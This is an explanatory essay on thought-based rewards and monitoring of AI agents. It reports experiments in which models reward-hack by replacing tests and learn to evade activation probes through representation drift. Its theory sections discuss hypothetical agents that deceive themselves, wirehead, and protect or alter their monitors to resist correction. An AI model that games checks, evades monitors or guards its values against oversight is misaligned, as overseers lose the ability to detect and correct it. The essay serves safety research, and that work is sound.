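In the runs with a simple probe penalty, the model first exploited errors that the probe had from the start. Drift appeared only after reward hacking had become common, and reached −0.24 on average. The penalty used a probe on layer 22 of 36. Similar probes on other layers showed some drift at layer 18, none at layer 9 and slightly positive drift at layers 27 and 35. Drift from training in general would probably have been more even across layers, so this pattern suggests that the penalty caused it.

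*The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), introduced this way of measuring drift. Wong and colleagues cite it for the finding that models shift their representations when the probe's score is part of the loss. They present their own result as contrary to it, because an ordinary reward penalty was enough to cause drift. Differences in set-up may explain this. The earlier experiments used models that the researchers had primed to cheat, and in the newer ones drift came late, so a shorter run or a weaker penalty might not have shown it. Reward-only training is therefore less safe for the probe than the mathematics of a single update might suggest, though neither study shows how much safer it is than putting the probe in the loss.

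Gupta and Jenner (2025), like Baker and colleagues, found that models trained against a monitor can learn to pass its checks while keeping the behaviour the training was meant to remove.

Wong and colleagues then built a better probe from examples of the exploit itself. They trained it on responses from three of their earlier unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty. The probe caught 92% of exploits in a test set, well above what the incentive calculation requires. Reward hacking never took hold in the repeated runs, and drift was 0.0.

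The probe also suppressed the behaviour in seven runs with new seeds, but drift in those runs averaged −0.32, about as much as with the weak probe. A new seed only reshuffles the training problems, so even a probe built for the exact task, model and exploit was reliable only when the training history was also the same. A developer can't usually complete a full training run without protection just to build a probe for a second run. The comparison also rests on three repeated runs and used easier problems than most of the other programming experiments.

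In a further run, the researchers set the original probe to flag responses very readily, and it initially flagged about 60% of them. The model never took up the exploit, so practically all of these alarms were false. Over 400 steps the alarms nearly disappeared because the model's representations changed. When the researchers then tested the probe on known exploits, it caught 48%, down from 89% before the run. False alarms alone had changed the representations in a way that would hide real exploits later. Judging a reader by whether misbehaviour stops would miss this problem, because the model's behaviour gave no sign of it.

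### Judges that fail together

Language-model judges read only text, so drift doesn't affect them, but they also lost accuracy. Wong and colleagues tested four judges that had performed about equally before training. The more capable judges lost less accuracy. The model trained with GLM 5.1, the best judge, solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting a judge reason before giving its verdict helped Qwen3 235B and hurt GLM 5.1.

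They also checked whether judges that had played no part in training would notice what the training judge missed. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of the other three judges fell by 30% to 34%, so the judges missed many of the same things even though they came from different companies. This matters for the proposal to keep one reader out of training as an independent check. MacDermott calculated that a held-back test would have a large benefit, provided that training against one test doesn't also teach the model to pass the other.

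### Penalty strength and difficulty

A stronger penalty makes the exploit less profitable, but it also increases what the model gains by changing the monitor's verdict. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, how readily the monitor raised an alarm, and whether the penalty rose with the monitor's score or applied only above a threshold. They summarized these settings as the ratio of the average penalty to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. Runs with a higher ratio had less reward hacking (correlation −0.65). Among the probes, they also had more negative drift, but this correlation was weaker (−0.24).

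The strongest setting used a penalty proportional to the probe's score and weighted at twice the reward for a correct answer. In 40% of runs at this setting, the model stopped producing correct programs altogether. In such a run, the penalty far outweighs the reward for solving problems, so the model can learn almost nothing except how to avoid the penalty.

Screening can avoid part of the problem by leaving flagged responses out of the update instead of penalizing them, so the model learns nothing from them. With probes, screening eliminated drift, presumably because the model no longer gained by making a flagged response look innocent. Reward hacking still occurred because responses that the probe missed still earned full reward. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

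Screening out reward hacking didn't reliably prevent it, even with perfect labels. When Wong and colleagues removed every response that met their definition of reward hacking, the model still learned the behaviour in four of ten runs. The definition didn't cover programs that replaced the tests if they also solved the problem or if they failed anyway. These programs stayed in training, and the model learned from them to replace tests. Screening only removed some examples of the behaviour, whereas a penalty would have trained the model against it.

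Reward hacking was also more common when the task was harder. The model could initially solve only 20% of the standard programming set, and without a monitor, every run on that set ended in reward hacking. On an easier set, where the model started at 49%, only 60% of runs did, and the exploit took hold about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of training on the easier set barely changed the result, so the easier problems hadn't merely delayed the hacking. The inequality above gives a plausible reason. When honest answers succeed more often, the gap between true and false alarms can be smaller. It must exceed 80 points when $s$ is 20%, but only 51 when $s$ is 49%.

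### Better designs

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used screening with the probes. They used a stronger judge where one was available. The table gives the change in the rate of reward hacking compared with unmonitored training.

| Task and monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
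|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical advice, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

On the medical task, both improved monitors reduced flattery to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge didn't lower it. On the biographies, only the judge solved the problem. The probe for this task had detected 68% of invented claims in its training data, but only about 30% of the bad biographies that the model produced during training.

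This seems to conflict with *Features as Rewards*, where probes for false claims worked well. However, Prasad and colleagues trained their probes on the same kind of answers they later scored, and their probe distinguished false claims from true ones far better on test data. They also rewarded the model for fixing false claims rather than penalizing it for making them, and they ran the probes on a frozen copy of the model. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results, but no experiment has yet varied them one at a time.

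The improved designs also relied on knowing the flaw, because the researchers set the alarm threshold for the medical and biography probes with labelled examples from the task itself. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that real exploits are likely to be more varied and harder to label than those in their experiments, that they tested only one small model, and that better probes may exist. They present monitoring as a supplement to careful task design.

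### What small models can test

These results bear on only part of Byrnes's proposal. He wants thought-based rewards for an agent that learns mostly from its own experience, plans over long periods and evaluates each plan with a value function. Qwen3-4B got nearly all its abilities from human text. It answered each prompt in a single turn without written reasoning, so there was no later stage at which a concealed plan could succeed. It could learn that a certain kind of program earns reward, but the experiment gives no reason to think it intended to deceive anyone, even when a probe trained on deception flagged it.

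The experiments therefore can't show whether a reader's reward would make a planning agent dislike deception or only dislike setting off the reader, since either could reduce reward hacking. The failures are also only weak evidence against Byrnes, who already expected this kind of training to go badly in language models. His defence of the brain's arrangement depends on the reward updating desires without changing the beliefs that the reader examines, but every model in these experiments used the same weights for desires and beliefs.

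They are more informative about that dependence. His separation is meant to prevent the kind of failure seen in the run where false alarms ruined a probe, and that failure happened in a small model that could not reason about its monitor. This makes the separation look more necessary, but it isn't evidence that anyone can build it. A fairer test would apply a reader's reward only to the value function, in an agent that has to plan over many steps, and then measure drift in the world-model.

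Some of the lessons should carry over to more capable agents because they concern the reward rather than the model. Any agent that learns from a reader's consistent errors will learn to exploit them, and a penalty is less necessary when honest effort often succeeds. Findings about how quickly an agent discovers those errors may not carry over. Wong and colleagues expect that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways and that probes for them may be harder to train.

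### What developers say they do

Developers' published statements focus on reading the chain of thought without rewarding it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring this text could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and reports a widespread worry that changes in training could make it less effective. OpenAI considers letting graders score the chain of thought during reinforcement learning one of the clearest risks, and wants to keep the text useful for monitoring for as long as possible. OpenAI also investigated the effects of accidentally grading reasoning itself, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis.

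OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now tests how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before release. It requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its next stage, and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It monitors all internal use of models with access to tools. OpenAI tightened these safeguards after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it trains its frontier models without live internet access.

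On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, including their activations, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their overseers and whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they won't get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Goodfire has used activation readers as rewards in its own research, but here it will use them to check a training run. If OpenAI changes its training in response to Goodfire's findings, the readers will still exert some selection pressure on the models, but far less than a penalty on every response would.

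## What an agent rewarded for its thoughts would come to want

Even if the developers of the accounting assistant fix their reader so that it responds only to plans to conceal a payment and training doesn't degrade it, they can't conclude that the assistant will want to be honest, or even that it will want a good score from the reader. The reader helps to set the reward, but the assistant chooses between plans using its value function, which learns only from past rewards.

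Byrnes illustrates the gap between predicting a reward and wanting it with cocaine, which he has never taken. He knows it would give him intense feelings, yet he feels almost nothing when he imagines taking it. His world-model makes the right prediction, but his value function learns mainly from first-hand experience, such as the drug use that gets people addicted, and hardly at all from reading neuroscience papers. An AI could likewise know exactly which thoughts earn reward and have no desire to think them.

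An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from first-hand experience. Byrnes says that, as a first approximation, whatever thought is active when a reward arrives gets the credit. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett tells of a date on which she took the fluttering in her stomach for love, then found out that evening that she was coming down with flu. Once one thing predicts a reward well, the value function has no error left from which to learn about anything else. If the assistant already expects a reward of 5 whenever it writes to the owner, and the reader then gives it 5 for its honest intention while it writes, the error is zero. The assistant will value writing to the owner but not honesty. To change that, it would have to write some letters without the honest intention and not receive the reward.

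Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, generalizes the point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He thinks the word "reward" misleads people and suggests "cognition-updater" instead. In his example, a person presses a reward button each time an AI puts trash in a can. The AI is thinking about trash at those moments, so the updates strengthen the thoughts that led it to put the trash away. Later the AI realizes it could press the button itself, but doing so would turn it into an AI that presses buttons, which an AI that cares about trash has no reason to want.

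A note that Turner added in 2023 restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without planning ahead. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* cites an objection from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. The obvious example is a program that plans by applying its true reward function to imagined positions. Turner has also become less confident since then. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so they may already be thinking about reward when they receive it, and it would then reinforce those thoughts. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce an agent that prefers reward to finishing its task. An agent of Byrnes's kind, which judges plans by learned estimates, would plausibly tend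 to be indifferent to reward, but that isn't guaranteed.

The lag between reward and desire is most dangerous for plans that an agent needs to carry out only once. *Reward Function Design* points out that an update comes too late if an AI has already sent a copy of itself onto the internet or edited its reward function. A thought-based reward has an advantage here because it can change what the agent wants before the agent acts. Suppose the assistant values a new scheme for concealment at +1 and honesty at 0. While it is still considering the scheme, the reader's penalty produces a reward of −4. The error is −5, and if the value function corrects 30% of it, the scheme's value falls to −0.5. The assistant then prefers honesty before it has done anything. With an outcome-based reward, the value would have stayed at +1 until the assistant hid the money. The advantage disappears if the assistant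 acts before it has represented the scheme clearly enough for the reader to recognize it.

### Rewards from imagination

An agent that can earn reward by thinking may find thoughts that earn a good reward with no effort. For example, an agent might be rewarded whenever it thinks of its friend as happy. Helping her earns 5, minus 3 for the effort. Imagining her happy earns only 2 but takes no effort. Both come to 2, so the reward gives the agent no reason to help her rather than imagine her happy.

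The designers could pay less for imagining. If imagining pays a fraction $k$ of what helping pays, helping wins when

$$5 - 3 > 5k,$$

that is, when $k$ is below 0.4. But helping might take an afternoon and imagining a minute. An agent that can imagine the scene 100 times while it would otherwise be helping will prefer to help only if $k$ is below 0.004. A discount that small amounts to a reader that can tell what the agent believes from what it merely pictures.

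Another remedy is to reward changes in the agent's thoughts instead of the thoughts themselves. The agent would then gain 2 by picturing the friend happy and lose 2 by returning to the belief that she is miserable, so a daydream would earn nothing overall. Real help changes the belief for longer, so the agent keeps the reward, but it would also keep the reward if it acquired a lasting false belief that she is happy.

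People often seek imagined approval, which Byrnes takes as a human parallel. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he gives an optimistic and a pessimistic view of this motive. On the optimistic view, people can behave well because of how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and this gives them no reason to manipulate anyone, since they can't brainwash an imagined observer. On the pessimistic view, some people write themselves into fan fiction so that the hero can compliment them. People's behavior also tends to deteriorate when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others, which suggests that imagined approval needs occasional contact with real approval. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive a large imbalance of power, but only under certain arrangements. His examples illustrate this possibility but don't test whether imagined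 approval trains a brain in the way his theory requires.

An agent that prefers real happiness to imagined happiness could still go badly wrong. Byrnes thinks that Sympathy Reward, the reward for believing that others feel good, would by itself produce a ruthless AI that might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. The system reading the AI's thoughts would be accurate, since the people would feel pleasure and the AI would know it. In humans, he says, Approval Reward counteracts this because people take pride in respecting what others want. An AI would need the right balance between the two. Byrnes reasons that very weak sympathy does nothing and very strong sympathy overwhelms everything else, so some strength in between should work. But this doesn't follow, since sympathy could begin to override people's wishes as soon as it is strong enough to matter. He admits that the argument isn't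 conclusive and that he doesn't know the right setting.

### Avoiding the thought

When the thought of a friend's suffering is unpleasant, a person can relieve the suffering or stop thinking about it. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes several ways people avoid the thought. The simplest is to look away. People can also see the sufferer as a kind of machine, as an enemy or as someone unimportant, or persuade themselves that she is doing fine. He finds it more puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. Part of his answer is that people enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate, that anxiety pulls their attention back, and that they have other social drives, such as love.

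A psychology experiment gives some support to the idea that people dehumanize others partly to avoid an unpleasant feeling. The University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* describes work led by Daryl Cameron on people's reactions to a member of a stigmatized group. Participants who expected empathy to be exhausting tended to dehumanize the person. When the researchers suggested that empathy would be inspiring and rewarding, the effect disappeared, though participants didn't become more likely to humanize the person. The experiment doesn't show that a reward circuit like Byrnes's produces the unpleasant feeling, and an AI might respond to a penalty quite differently.

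Whether an agent avoids bad news depends partly on how its reader handles uncertainty. Suppose the agent believes with probability $p = 0.3$ that its friend is in trouble. One reader imposes a penalty of $10p$, so the agent loses 3 when it thinks about her. If it phones her, it has a 30% chance of becoming certain of the trouble and losing 10, and a 70% chance of losing nothing. The average loss is still 3, and the call might let the agent help. A second reader imposes a penalty of 10 only when $p$ exceeds 0.5. Now the agent loses nothing by staying uncertain and 3 on average by phoning. This reader never wrongly reports that the agent thinks trouble is likely, but it still gives the agent a reason not to find out.

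The first reader also has a weakness, because it penalizes the belief only while the agent is thinking about it. An agent can avoid the penalty by thinking about the weather, even though its stored estimate is still 0.3. Byrnes suggests that designers should also reward an AI for paying attention to people.

An agent may also learn to act without the penalized thought. When Byrnes got his first smartphone, he would take it out because he planned to check Twitter. After a while, he found himself reaching for it with no idea why. The action had led to reward so often that he had come to want it directly, without thinking of the reason. The accounting assistant might at first leave out second payments to hide them, and eventually leave out any line marked "adjustment" just from habit. If the deliberate plan earns −4 and the habit earns +1, training favours the habit. The reader is right not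 to penalize the habit, since the assistant no longer plans to conceal anything, but the owner is still as badly informed as before.

A penalty can also damage the assistant's ability to reason about danger. To check whether a summary misleads, the assistant has to think about how the owner could misread it. Even if the reader penalizes only the intention to deceive, the value function might also assign a low value to this check because the two thoughts are similar. The assistant would normally unlearn this mistake by making the check and receiving no penalty, but if it avoids the thought, it never gets that experience.

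### Self-deception

A false belief could earn more than any daydream, because a reader that tells beliefs from imagination would still reward it. Two ways of scoring a plan differ on this. Let $H$ mean that the friend is happy next week. An agent can judge a plan $a$ by how strongly it expects to believe $H$ afterwards, or by how likely $H$ is according to its present beliefs:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,b_{\text{later}}(H) \mid a\,] \qquad \text{or} \qquad P_{\text{now}}(H \mid a).$$

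If an agent updates its beliefs honestly, the confidence it expects to have later in $H$, that its friend is happy, equals the probability it now assigns to $H$. For example, if it thinks a visit would make her happy with probability 0.9, it also expects its later confidence to average 0.9. The two can differ if the agent can alter its own memory. It could skip the visit, erase every sign of trouble and plant a reassuring memory. Its later confidence would then be 1.0, even though it now thinks she has only a 20% chance of being happy without a visit. An agent that maximizes its later confidence would therefore edit its memory, while one that maximizes the probability it now assigns to her being happy would visit her.

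Byrnes expects the agents he has in mind to behave more like the second. In *Plan for mediocre alignment* (2023), he imagines a supervillain who threatens to blow up the moon. Byrnes likes the moon, but he wouldn't alter his mind to believe that it is a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he would judge that plan with his current value function, which assigns value to the real moon. A commenter replied that humans fail to resist this kind of self-deception all the time.

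Both can be right, because people rarely decide to deceive themselves. Someone glances at a reassuring piece of evidence and feels better, and the relief makes the next such glance more likely. The value function never evaluates a plan for self-deception. Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires doesn't prevent this, because desires still influence what evidence the agent looks for, and its beliefs can be reasonable given the little it has seen.

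### Wireheading and the delusion box

Researchers call it wireheading when an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The name comes from experiments in which a rat pressed a lever to send current through a wire in its brain. The rat would keep pressing the lever for as long as 24 hours, without stopping to eat, drink or rest, until it collapsed.

Byrnes thinks most people have a weak form of this drive, since they want to feel good but also care about other things. He expects an AI could acquire one if it has a concept of its own reward and that concept gets credit when reward arrives. Such an AI could be dangerous even if it ended up in a state that looked harmless, like a person lost in a drug high. Before entering that state, it would foresee that its developers would notice and repair it, and to stop them it might seize the power grid or build a second AI to guard it.

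Turner recommends keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can predict what pressing the button would do to its values. Developers can't keep an agent away from its own thoughts in the same way. If its reward depends on those thoughts, the agent can stumble on a rewarding one from its first day of training, long before it understands what repeating the thought will do to it.

The older theory of wireheading is about idealized agents that plan perfectly. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, 2011) gives such agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. An agent that maximizes reward uses the box to show itself the highest possible reward. An agent whose goal is to make a certain observation uses the box to produce it, and an agent that wants to predict its observations uses the box to make them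 predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone, because it can't learn anything from observations it wrote itself, but this agent doesn't care whether anyone's friend is happy.

Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). His agent infers a model of its environment from its observations, then computes utility from the state of that model. An assistant of this kind could show itself a forged bank statement, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because its present model includes the forgery and predicts that the supplier will still have been paid twice. Hibbard also argued that, under some usual assumptions, such an agent wouldn't choose to modify its utility function.

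Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, described another arrangement in *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017), building on work by Daniel Dewey. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a box outside the agent computes reward, and a clever enough agent predicts the box's output and tries to raise it, by tampering if necessary. An observation-utility agent has the same box inside its planner. It predicts what it will observe if it follows a plan, then scores that prediction with the current box. It scores a plan to rewrite the box in the same way, so the higher scores a rewritten box would give don't count in the plan's favor. This protects the scoring rule but not the observations, because a rule that scores bank statements will also give a high score to a forged one.

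| Agent | What it maximizes | Would it rewrite the scoring rule? | Would it fake its observations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | The reward it expects to receive | Yes | Yes |
| Observation-utility | The present rule's score for expected observations | No | Yes, if fakes score well |
| Model-based utility | The present rule's score for the expected state of the world | No | No |

The better protection requires more from the designers. Demski's simplest case assumes a fixed utility function that the designers know how to estimate from the agent's observations. Hibbard's proposal requires them to write a specification that will match the right structure in a model the agent hasn't learned yet. He acknowledged that this builds in assumptions about the environment and won't work in every possible environment. His agent therefore avoids delusion only if somebody has already solved the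 pointers problem. If the specification picks out "the owner believes the supplier was paid once" instead of "the supplier was paid once", the agent will forge the statement and show it to the owner.

Byrnes puts brain-like AGI closer to the observation-utility agent than to the reward maximizer, because the AGI judges plans with its current value function. Unlike Demski's fixed rule, however, that value function changes as the agent learns. The agent may reject self-deception at first, then gain some reward from it by accident and find it a little more attractive afterward.

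### Sculpting desires

This leaves designers with a dilemma that Byrnes calls over-sculpting and under-sculpting. Each update to the value function brings the agent's desires closer to the reward function. Too few updates leave the desires more or less random, while too many make them fit so closely that the agent exploits the reward function's errors. If the reward includes people's approval, an over-sculpted AI might kidnap their families to get it. If it includes the output of a system that reads the AI's thoughts, the AI will come to like the thoughts that the system scores too highly.

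Designers could stop some or all of the updates before that happens. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* examines several ways to do this. The most extreme is to find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the AI's world-model, set its value very high by hand, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. A milder way resembles Byrnes's proposal for a gated person-detector in the brain that learns only when other people are present.

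If an agent's updates stop early, its desires depend on the path that training took. Two accounting assistants might have the same reward function, but one spends its first month on simple accounts where honesty always earns the most reward, while the other discovers in its first week how to hide payments without anyone noticing. If their desires freeze after a month, only the first will want to be honest. Developers can study a reward function to see what would score highly, but they would find it much harder to predict which desires an agent will have when its updates stop.

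Byrnes considers this the minor problem. He thinks the major one is that the agent's concepts keep changing after its desires stop changing. He gives the example of an AI that wants to be helpful and meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist whom it could talk out of his faith. Some of what people mean by "helpful" favours doing this and some doesn't. A person would consider how they feel about each possibility, which amounts to querying their reward function again. An AI whose desires no longer update might form a preference more or less at random, or replace the old concept with new ones that it has no feelings about.

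Byrnes suspects that people underestimate this problem because the concept of "flourishing" seems to extend smoothly to new cases. It seems to do so because "flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good", so people use all of their own moral reasoning to judge whether some strange future counts. A commenter objected that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from human text and later training. Byrnes replied, in effect, that such cases aren't truly new to a model that has read a great deal of science fiction and people's reactions to it. The disagreement is hard to settle, since any case used as a test today may resemble something in the training data.

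Byrnes originally believed thought-based rewards, as in the Omega case, were valuable partly because they paused updates. He has since called this a mistake of emphasis in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He now says that pausing by itself produces phobias and risk aversion. For example, someone who panics at the thought of any spider may never learn that garden spiders are harmless, because each panic reinforces the fear. The Omega case turns out well because the reward depends on the right thing, the belief that the aliens are happy.

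The same notes apply the dilemma to the readers. If a reader keeps learning from new labels, the world will eventually change so much that the labels no longer mean what the designers intended. If it stops learning, the agent's concepts will shift until the reader's old training no longer fits them. Byrnes finds both outcomes intuitively unacceptable and says he goes back and forth between the two options, but he leans towards continued learning, mainly because humans already live with that risk.

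### Protecting or altering the reader

The agent has reason to protect or change the reader, since the reader influences what the agent will want later. Byrnes expects an AI that cares about the distant future to resist such influence by default. He imagines a man in the middle of a long campaign to prevent nuclear war. Somebody offers the man a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses, because his campaign would fail if he stopped caring about it. Likewise, an assistant with a large project might switch off a reader that was about to make the project less attractive to it.

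This argument doesn't apply to every desire. People often welcome changes in what they want as they get older, and credit them to wisdom. They sometimes even alter their own rewards on purpose. An alcoholic who wants to stay sober may take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, so that the reward agrees with the value he already holds. An assistant that valued honesty might similarly make the reader of its thoughts stricter, though one that had come to enjoy concealment would prefer to weaken it.

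An AI would have more ways to do this than a person. It could lower the learning rate of its value function, inspect each update and undo the ones it disliked, or build a successor with different code. Even without access to the code, it might learn which images to call up to get a particular response from its reader. Byrnes can't cry at will, for example, but he can produce a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in cold rain. If the reader learns continually, the agent could also affect what the reader learns by choosing its thoughts at the right moments.

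Turner's argument is less reassuring here than it is about wireheading. An AI that cares about trash doesn't want to press the reward button for its own sake. But Quintin Pope pointed out to Turner that it would probably still want control of the button, so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values in ways it wouldn't endorse. The accounting assistant could want control of its reader for the same reason, even if it didn't care about its score. If it valued honesty when it gained that control, it would preserve that value along with any mistakes in its idea of what honesty requires, and its developers would have lost one way to correct those mistakes.
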